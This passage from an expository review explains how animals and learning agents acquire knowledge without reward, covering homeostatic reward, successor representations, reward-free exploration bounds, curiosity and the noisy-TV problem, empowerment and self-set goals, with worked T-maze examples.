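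Following could be a reflex, but young birds will also learn a new action for the sake of such an object. In 1969 Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported that day-old chicks and ducklings learned to step on a pedal that switched on a rotating, flashing light.

Early exposure works alongside inborn preferences. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues kept chicks in the dark and then showed them either a rotating red box or a stuffed hen. The chicks came to prefer what they had seen. A day later, however, their preferences had shifted towards the hen, even among chicks that had seen only the box. Later tests suggested that the arrangement of a head and neck attracted them. Chicks therefore seem to hatch with a rough template for a mother, and experience supplies the particular one, which can be a red box if they see nothing more suitable early enough.

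### Reward as a return to balance

Food, water and salt have in common that their value rises and falls with the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a definition of reward on this. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point, its ideal level. The drive *D* measures how far the body is from its set points overall:

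$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the level of quantity *i* at time *t*, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows. $H_t$ stands for all the levels together. If an outcome changes them by $K_t$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a single shortage produces a drive equal to its square. A rat 3 units short of energy has a drive of 9. A mouthful of food worth 1 unit lowers this to 4, so the reward is 5. When the rat is only 1 unit short, the same mouthful gives a reward of 1, and when it is at the set point, the reward is −1.

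Suppose the hungry rat is also 4 units short of water. Its drive is the square root of 3⁴ + 4⁴, or about 18.4. The mouthful of food lowers this to 16.5, a reward of 1.9, while a unit of water gives a reward of about 5.6. Thirst has made the food less attractive, and the rat should drink first.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximizing this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, if it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A rat that goes straight from a drive of 9 to a drive of 4 collects 5. So does one that first lets its drive climb to 25, since −16 + 21 is also 5. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the detour is worth −16 + 0.9 × 21 = 2.9, so the agent does better to go straight.

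Animals find food rewarding as soon as they taste it, long before they digest it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate what the food will do to the body, and that this estimate determines the reward. On this view, saccharin is attractive because its sweetness makes animals overestimate its effect on the body. The proposal also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach.

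The formula accounts for the reversal with salt, since a salty mouthful moves a depleted rat towards its set point and a well-supplied one away from it. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* used a model of this kind to simulate rats both approaching and avoiding salt. Whether a rat needs to taste a food again depends on how it stores what it has learned. If it remembers what each action brings, it can work out the new reward as soon as its body changes. If it has stored only how well each action turned out in each bodily state, it has no basis for predicting the reward in a state it has never been in.

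### Where inborn rewards come from

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the set points come from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, so one might expect it to make reproduction the only reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated learning agents, keeping the reward an agent learned from separate from its fitness, the score by which they judged its whole life. They tried thousands of reward functions, the rules that assign a reward to each situation, to find the one that led to the most fitness.

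In the first simulation, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from one life to the next. The agent gained a point of fitness each time it ate and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave large rewards for having just eaten, −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst. The penalty had to be small, because an agent penalized too heavily for thirst did not eat often enough.

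An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that drinking helps, but it would have to do so within one lifetime, from meals that come long after the drink. A penalty for thirst gives it immediate feedback. The same penalty is useful in every lifetime because thirst always prevents eating, whereas the route to water varies and is left for the agent to learn. Eating would be enough as the only reward if the agent had enough time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method, so other rewards help because of the learner's limits.

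Those limits can be in what the agent perceives as well as in how long it lives. In a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at a different end, and it could not see a worm until it was on the same square. The agent planned as though it could see everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently, a simple relative of the curiosity that engineers build into machines. With this reward function, the agent ate about 409 worms.

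Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the same reasoning to design in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argue that a limited agent may serve its designer better if its reward differs from the designer's own goal. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about leaving descendants, but that for anyone who understands less, it helps to value eating and sex for their own sake.

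The researchers searched exhaustively for rewards in these simulations and chose in advance which features a reward could depend on, so the results do not show that evolution would find such rewards. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection because its agents inherit slightly altered copies of a parent's reward function and die of hunger or old age.

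Another of Singh and colleagues' simulations is the closest to the experiment with rats in the empty maze. Food came in boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, every box was empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best reward function penalized a half-open box slightly less than a closed one, even when the box was empty. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and when the food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

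## How can a machine learn its surroundings without reward and use the knowledge later?

The simulated agent that opened empty boxes still had small penalties to guide it. If the surroundings offer no reward or penalty of any kind, what an agent gains from exploring them depends on what it stores. The simplest reinforcement learners store only estimated values. After a step from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r*, such a learner computes an error:

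$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

It then adjusts *V(s)* by a fraction of this error. In an empty maze *r* is always 0, so if the estimates also start at 0, every error is 0. The agent can wander for ten days and end with the values it started with.

Food does not correct the agent's stored values immediately. Suppose we carry the agent to the right arm of the T-maze, R, and let it eat there. The value of R rises, but the agent has never turned right at the junction J and then found food, so its stored value for turning right is still 0. Even if the agent finds the food by itself, the simplest form of the rule passes value back only one state per run. With one state for each unit of Tolman and Honzik's 14-unit maze, the first junction would keep its old value until the fourteenth fed run, whereas their late-fed rats caught up after one.

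### Learning where each place leads

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed that the same kind of learning can predict future places instead of future reward. The result is the successor representation, a table *M* with a row and a column for every state. The entry *M(s, s′)* is the number of visits to *s′* that an agent can expect if it starts from *s*, with a visit *t* steps ahead counting as $\gamma^t$:

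$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

Here *P* holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the agent's policy. The identity matrix *I* counts the state the agent is already in. If *r* lists the reward in each state, one multiplication gives the value of every state, $V = Mr$.

For an agent that tosses a fair coin at J, with trials that end in either arm and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the table for the T-maze is:

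| Starting from | S | J | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From J, the agent reaches R one step later on half its runs, so *M*(J, R) is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. From S it needs one more step, which gives 0.405. The agent can learn these numbers in an empty maze because it observes where each step takes it and can correct its predictions about places, even when its predictions about reward produce no errors to learn from.

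Now we put food worth 1 in R and let the agent discover it there. The value of R becomes 1, the value of J becomes 0.45 and the value of S becomes 0.405, all without another run. The value of L stays at 0, so on the next trial the agent turns right. (The earlier values for a coin-tossing agent were 0.5 and 0.45 because that calculation counted the reward on the step into R. Here the reward belongs to R itself, and the agent discounts it once more.)

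*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a simulated maze. The agent first explored at random. The researchers then placed it repeatedly at the reward, so that it never experienced a rewarded journey. On the first test run, the agent with a successor representation took the shortest path from the start. A comparison agent that stored only values could not do this, even though it could look one step ahead.

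The same agent failed when Russek and colleagues blocked the route it had learned to the reward. They let the agent discover the barrier from the square beside it, which corrected one row of the table. The rows for squares nearer the start still predicted a clear path, so the agent walked up to the barrier instead of taking the detour. An agent that stores the one-step probabilities *P* and recalculates *M* before each decision avoids this mistake but needs more computation.

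### The influence of old habits

*M* describes the future under the policy that the agent followed while exploring. If the agent in the T-maze had turned left nine times out of ten, *M*(S, R) would be 0.081 instead of 0.405, and food in R would add only a fifth as much to the value of S. If it had always turned left, food in R would add nothing. This does no harm in a maze with a single junction, because the agent can still compare the two arms when it gets there. But if the agent must first choose between S and a path that leads elsewhere, the low value of S could steer it away from the food.

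Russek and colleagues showed this with a maze. Their agent learned to reach one reward from two starting points, then found a larger reward elsewhere. From one starting point it still headed for the smaller reward, because its predictions included its old habit of turning that way. Recalculating *M* did not help, because *P* included the same habit. Replaying stored steps between decisions did help, with each replay assuming that the agent would continue with the best action now available. After 10,000 replayed steps, it headed for the larger reward.

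This defect may make the successor representation a better model of rats. Menezes and colleagues simulated the experiments in which the benefit of exploring depended on where each unrewarded trial ended, giving their agents 50 trials without reward and 50 with it. Agents whose early trials had ended at the future reward site learned fastest, as the rats did. Agents that had explored without a fixed end point took longer to learn the task than that group, but still did better than agents with no earlier experience. The kind of exploration made no such difference to a comparison agent that learned action values and a model of individual steps, without a successor representation.

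When trials ended at a target, however, the researchers had the agent replay the experience of staying there, to imitate a rat's confinement in the end box. Agents that could not update their predictions this way failed to master the task. The agents that explored without a fixed end point did not get this replay, so it may account for part of the difference.

### Many rewards at once

An agent can also avoid depending on one old policy by learning many policies together, along with the future that each would produce. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representations do this with short lists of numbers. One list, *B(s′)*, describes each state as a destination. Another, *F(s, a, z)*, describes what follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and then using the policy with label *z*, which is itself a list of numbers. In simplified form:

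$$M_z(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')$$

When somebody supplies a reward *r*, the agent turns it into a label by adding up the destinations, each weighted by its reward:

$$z = \sum_{s'} r(s')\,B(s')$$

The value of an action is then $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$, and the policy for *z* picks the action with the highest value. The agent trains without a task reward, drawing labels at random and learning how it would act for each one.

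In the T-maze, each list needs only two numbers. Let *B*(L) be (1, 0), *B*(R) be (0, 1), and the other two states be (0, 0). Food worth 1 in R gives the label (0, 1). The forward list is (0, 0.9) for turning right at J and (0.9, 0) for turning left, so turning right is worth 0.9 and turning left is worth 0. Going forward from S is worth 0.81, twice the random walker's 0.405, because the agent will now turn right at J every time.

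*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) compares forward-backward learning with successor features, an earlier extension of the successor representation. Successor features work only for rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. In a continuous space, a reward for being close to one chosen point would need infinitely many features. Forward-backward learning relaxes this restriction considerably, but it still has to compress the environment into short lists of numbers. Rewards that differ only in details lost in the compression will get the same label.

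### How much exploration is enough?

So far the agent has only wandered, which works in a T-maze but can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner of a larger environment. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much experience an agent needs to prepare for any reward function. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must find a nearly optimal policy from its records, without further access to the environment.

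"Reward-free" here means that the environment provides no reward during exploration; the algorithm creates temporary rewards of its own. For each state and time step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection and uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities. Once the real reward is given, it plans with these estimates.

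Some states are so hard to reach that no policy could collect enough data about them. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy reaches one state once in a million attempts. The algorithm can ignore such states, because a reward there would hardly change the value of any policy.

Jin and colleagues proved that their method needs a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states, and that no method can avoid this. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, have since settled how the minimum also depends on the length of an episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is:

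$$\frac{N^2 A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode and *ε* how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. Halving *ε* quadruples the exploration needed. The figure applies when the effects of an action may differ from step to step. An earlier algorithm already achieves it, so there is little room for improvement.

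The experience an agent needs grows with *N*, the number of states, if it knows its single reward in advance, and with *N*² if it must be ready for any reward. In a grid of 100 squares, the second agent therefore needs roughly 100 times as much experience. It has to estimate the probability of every possible next state, whereas an agent with one known reward only has to estimate how good the next state will be on average, which is one number for each action.

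Between these extremes, an agent may know that its objective is on some list. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning good policies for *K* known reward functions takes only about log *K* times as much experience as learning one. For 1,000 reward functions that is a factor of about 7, whereas learning each separately would take 1,000 times as much. In the 100-square grid, the list would need about 10⁴³ entries before it required as much experience as preparing for every possible reward. Even a long list of candidate objectives is therefore much better than no information. These results all assume a finite set of states that the agent can tell apart, which a robot with a camera does not have.

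### Must a capable agent have a world model?

The methods above set out to learn how the environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have such knowledge if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could do without it, because an agent can consult the world itself instead of a model of it.

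Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. It need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They then show how an observer who sees only the agent's choices can work out the probability *p* that any action leads to any state. The error is at most:

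$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof relies on either-or choices. Suppose the junction in the T-maze is slippery, and a right turn leads to R with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for its next ten right turns: to end up in R at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. An agent that picks the more likely goal will choose "more than" when *k* is 6, since that happens about 65% of the time. When *k* is 7, it will choose "at most", which happens about 62% of the time. We can infer from this switch that the probability is near 0.7, and using more turns would make the estimate more precise.

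For an event with probability 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.11 with 50 sub-goals and 0.05 with 200. For an event with probability 0.01, the largest possible error with 50 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know very little about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not know the probabilities, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work.

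Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents trained from random wandering in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it, and shows that choices between just two sub-goals are enough at each level. Both results show that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also don't explain where the agent's goals come from, since somebody gives it a goal every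 time.

Letcher and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's learned values instead of its choices. A single set of values may not be enough to do this. Suppose an agent in the T-maze can walk back and only wants to return to S. Both arms are equally far from S, so they have the same value, and we cannot tell from the value of turning left which arm it leads to. If the agent has also learned values for reaching the lamp in R, those values differ between the two arms, so we can tell them apart.

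P-learning keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it fits them. The researchers prove that in a finite environment where each action has a certain outcome, one goal is enough to recover the world model with almost any reward function. If outcomes are random, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states, though fewer can be enough in practice. The researchers recovered almost perfect models of a small four-room maze using 1, 4 or 20 goals, depending on how random the maze's rules were.

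They also trained a simulated arm with two joints to move its fingertip to four positions. The learned values were only roughly right, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of 0.00012. They then used this model to train policies for three new goals, including one that specified how fast the joints should turn. These policies were nearly optimal, although the original agent had received rewards only for position.

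In another environment, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent learned to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The world models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so the agents had learned nearly the same things about the world, including the same mistakes, despite their different goals. Unlike the rats in the empty maze, these agents had learned from rewards throughout, but their knowledge could still be used for goals the rewards had never covered.

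### Language models without reward

Language models learn a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it harder to tell what they learn from exploring. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* that such models show the same pattern as Tolman's rats. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are openly available, on maths problems and on tasks that involve operating a computer or phone.

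In ordinary training of this kind, a model writes several answers to a question (four in the maths experiments), and a checker rewards the correct ones. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For the unrewarded stage, Xiong and colleagues left out the checker and gave every answer an advantage of 1. They kept the usual cap on how much each update could gain from making an answer more likely, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

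The table shows average scores, in per cent, on six sets of maths problems:

| Model | Before training | After unrewarded training | Reward throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
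| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without reward, and every model that began this way finished slightly ahead. The results on computer tasks were less consistent. On one test of phone use, a 3B Qwen model improved from 38.3% to 67.3% at choosing the right type of action, while a 7B model gained only 2 points. On a test of locating items on a screen, the 7B model got slightly worse.

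The largest gain in the table may have little to do with learning maths. Before training, the 8B Llama model scored 23.0% on a set of school-level problems, while the 1B model scored 26.8%. The larger model should not be worse at school maths, so its low score probably reflects some other difficulty, such as failing to finish or to present an answer properly. Unrewarded training raised its score to 64.4%, but most of that ability must have been there already.

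It is also unclear why the training rule should help. Suppose a simple model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Each time it answers A, training raises A's score by 0.3 units, and each time it answers B, training lowers A's score by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so giving every answer equal credit favours neither on average.

The actual rule divides each answer's contribution by its length, so the credit is not exactly equal. If A has 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and B has 50, the average push on A becomes 0.21/100 − 0.21/50, which is negative. Training then moves towards B because B is shorter. The rule therefore acts like a small reward for brevity at the start of each update. This could help a model that often reaches the limit of 3,072 tokens before giving an answer. Repeating the experiment without dividing by length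 would show how much the division matters.

Xiong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the improvement, but it assumes much of what it needs to explain. It requires the model writing the answers to already favour more useful tokens than a reference model does. The two models are identical when training begins, so the theorem's formula for the updated model then gives the original model, with no improvement.

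The advantage of starting without reward is small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points. The scores are the best averages from each training run, so they are more likely to reflect lucky fluctuations. Two of the six tests have only 30 and 40 questions, and five more correct answers on these two account for most of the 3.1-point gain for the 1.5B Qwen model. Each stage of maths training lasted 500 steps, so the models that went through both stages may have had twice as much training as those with reward throughout.

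Another problem with the comparison to rats is that the language models were given a stated objective from the start. They had no feedback on their answers, but they received every maths question in full, and their earlier training had already taught them to answer questions. A rat in an empty maze had no indication that reaching the end box would matter.

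## What does an agent aim for when nobody supplies an objective?

An agent with no objective still has to decide where to go next. The reward-free explorers described so far wandered at random or followed temporary rewards until somebody gave them a task. If no task ever comes, the agent needs another way to choose. Designers usually give it an intrinsic motivation, a reward computed from its own learning or options. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as:

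$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^e$ is the reward from the environment, $r^i$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Without an objective, $r^e$ is always 0, so the agent maximizes only the intrinsic reward. Any formula for $r^i$ builds in a preference, and the structure of the environment determines what the agent ends up doing to satisfy it.

### Surprise and novelty

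The simplest kind of artificial curiosity rewards an agent for being wrong. The agent predicts its next observation $o_{t+1}$, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction $\hat{o}_{t+1}$:

$$r^{i}_t = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

As the agent learns to predict one part of its surroundings, the reward there falls and it moves on to another. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained only on curiosity, without scores or any signal that a game had ended, learned to play many Atari video games. The researchers suggest that seeking novelty tends to raise the score because game designers lead players through a series of new situations. In two-player Pong, where the objective is to get the ball past the opponent, two curious agents learned to keep rallies going instead.

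An agent rewarded for its prediction error gets stuck on random noise. Suppose a screen in the left arm of the T-maze shows 0 or 1 at random at every step, and the agent can stay there. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so it receives the squared error, 0.25, as reward at every step, forever. The rest of the maze gives no reward once the agent has learned it, so the agent ends up watching the screen.

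An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random noise, which it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward and soon ran into the problem. One later remedy has the agent predict only the features of its observations that help reveal which action it took. This filters out a screen that flickers by itself, but it fails if the agent can change the picture. *CIG* (2026) describes test environments of this sort, in which the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

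An agent rewarded for visiting rarely seen states, instead of for surprise, can still be drawn to a screen that shows random pictures. A common novelty bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*. With this bonus, the hundredth visit to a junction earns 0.1. But if the screen has a million possible pictures, nearly every picture counts as a new state and earns 1.

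In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers added a random number from 0 to 11 to what an agent observed in one room of a four-room maze. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that was just learning to reach a set goal. However, the noise lowered the first agent's success rate by only about 11% and the second's by about 8%. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a noisy TV in a maze drastically slowed learning, but some agents eventually reached the reward consistently.

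### Learning progress

The error at the random screen never falls, so an agent can avoid the trap if its reward is the fall in its error instead of the error itself. Hou and colleagues do this with two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the logarithm of its squared error is $\varepsilon_t$. The other, *g*, estimates how large that logarithm would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is the difference:

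$$r^{i}_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose an update reduces the squared error at the lamp from 0.4 to 0.1. The reward for visiting the lamp is then ln 0.4 − ln 0.1, or about 1.39. The agent may get some reward from the screen at first, while it is learning that 0.5 is the best guess. After that, the error stays at 0.25 and the reward is 0.

The second network estimates an average because single observations can be misleading. The old model may happen to guess one picture correctly, which would make the agent seem to have got worse. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise follows a bell curve, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information the agent has gained about its environment. This is only a lower bound, so a larger reward doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned more. In their experiments with noisy environments, agents using the method explored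 more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents using existing methods.

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets 0 everywhere once it knows the whole T-maze, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another. In a larger environment it may keep finding things to learn indefinitely, but a learnable pattern on the wallpaper is as attractive to it as the route to food.

### Keeping options open

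An agent that has finished learning can still prefer places where it has more choice. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed that agents should seek situations in which their actions make the most difference to what they will perceive. They called this quantity empowerment and borrowed its formula from the theory of communication. A sequence of *n* actions, $A^n$, is like a message, and the sensor reading *n* steps later, $S_{t+n}$, is like the signal that arrives:

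$$E = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

*I* is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it will do. If the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

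To apply this to the T-maze, we let the agent stay put or walk back, and entering an arm no longer ends the trial. In one step from the junction J, the agent can reach the start S, the left arm L or the right arm R, or stay at J. These four outcomes give 2 bits. From either arm, it can only stay or return to J, which gives 1 bit. The agent therefore goes to the junction and stays there, even if R contains food.

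This preference depends on two choices that the designer makes: how far ahead the agent looks and what it can sense. The table shows its empowerment in bits:

| Place | One step ahead, senses where it is | Two steps ahead, senses where it is | One step ahead, senses only whether it is beside the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| J | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Within two steps the agent can reach every place from every other, so it no longer prefers the junction, J. If it senses only the lamp, R is as good as J. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a term to the formula that explicitly selects which parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

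Klyubin and colleagues also placed an agent on an open grid. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. Adding a pushable box raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also control where the box ends up. If the agent cannot sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

An agent that seeks empowerment isn't drawn to random noise on a screen, because it can't control what the screen shows. But a switch for turning the screen on and off would add to its options, even if the switch were pointless. A companion paper, *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv), describes an agent that lives in the dark and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful.

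*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the method as a complement to curiosity. An agent that knows what its actions do can use the method to pick out good places, but the method gives the agent no reason to learn what its actions do. *Active Inference* (2026) therefore distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. An agent that has never noticed a door in the right arm of a maze will undervalue that arm.

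### Options as a means and as an end

Klyubin and colleagues compare their proposal to the pursuit of power. They cite people and states that strive for money and control, and suggest that anyone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to more of both. This advice makes sense for someone who expects to have a purpose later. For example, an agent that doesn't yet know which arm of a maze will contain food should wait at the junction, one step from either arm. In a maze of 100 cells, the cells with the most empowerment over ten steps also tended to have the shortest average distance to all the others.

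An agent that wants options for a later purpose gives them up once it has that purpose. If food appears in R, it goes there, even though it will have only 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that maximizes empowerment alone stays at the junction, because having options is its only goal. The words "all else being equal" in the paper's title are therefore important. Empowerment does little harm as a way of choosing between otherwise equally good plans, but as an agent's only aim it can keep the agent from ever using the options it has accumulated.

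Empowerment accounts for survival only indirectly. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. This gives the agent a reason to eat, but only if it would otherwise starve within the *n* steps it looks ahead. The formula also leaves out other agents' options. If one chimpanzee gains status by pushing another down, its empowerment includes its own gain but not the other's loss.

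### Skills and doorways

Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent could bring about without teaching it to bring them about. In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published a method that does, called DIAYN, for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each episode the program draws a label *z* at random, and the agent acts with that label as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator *q*, sees only the state *s* and tries to guess the label. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, the reward is:

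$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. Suppose there are two labels and we look only at where the agent ends up in the T-maze. If it goes to R with both, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the reward is log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.5 = 0. If it goes left with one label and right with the other, the discriminator is always correct and the reward is 1 bit. With four labels, one for each place, the reward would be 2 bits, the same as the empowerment of the junction. Both formulas measure how much an outcome reveals about a choice.

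With this method, a simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips without any reward for moving. But the reward depends only on whether the discriminator can tell the skills apart, so a robot could earn full reward by holding its arm at slightly different angles and never crossing the room. Eysenbach and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving the discriminator only the position of a simulated ant's body, so the ant had to travel. This restriction built in the researchers' own preference for travelling.

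Other methods look for useful subgoals in the layout of the environment. A doorway between two rooms is a bottleneck, because every route from one room to the other goes through it. Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto proposed finding such places with a measure called betweenness. In its simplest form, the score of a place *v* is:

$$B(v) = \sum_{s,\,t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The sum covers all pairs of other places *s* and *t*, where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between them and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those routes that pass through *v*. In the T-maze, every route between any two of S, L and R passes through J, so J scores 3 and the other places score 0. The agent makes J a subgoal and practises getting there.

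J also had the highest empowerment, but in a building with several rooms the two measures are highest in different places. From a doorway one cell wide, an agent can stay, go forward or go back, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment. From the middle of a room it can also go left or right, which gives it 2.32 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment one step ahead therefore avoids the doorways that an agent looking for bottlenecks seeks out. But reaching a doorway is useful only to an agent that wants something on the other side, and betweenness counts a route to an empty cupboard as much as a route to the kitchen. An open field may also have no bottlenecks.

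### Agents that set their own goals

Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed agents that invent goals and practise reaching them. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) explain in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that such an agent typically has one function that represents a goal and another that measures progress towards it. In the T-maze, a goal could be the name of a place, and the second function could return 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise.

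The agent also needs a way to choose among its goals, and a common one is to pick the goal on which it is making the most learning progress. Suppose that over its last fifty attempts at each goal, its success rate stayed at 95% for reaching J, rose from 20% to 50% for reaching L, and stayed at 50% for making the random screen show a 1. It will practise reaching L next, because only that rate rose. Once it has mastered L, it will need another goal that is neither too easy nor impossible.

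An agent with no supplied objective sets its own goals, but only within the range its designer gives it. If its goals are all places to reach, it will never try to switch off a lamp. The designer also builds in the rule for choosing goals, which raises the question of what could justify it. If an agent's goals determine what it values, using those values to choose its goals is circular. Amir and colleagues point out that adding preferences about preferences only postpones the problem, since those would need justifying too.

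They propose choosing goals by how those goals organize experience. Like Bowling and colleagues, they treat a goal as a ranking of histories and gambles over them. Two ways of behaving are equivalent if their results rank equally under the goal, and each set of equally ranked results forms a "telic state". All routes to the park belong together for somebody who only wants to get there, but if that person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form a separate group.

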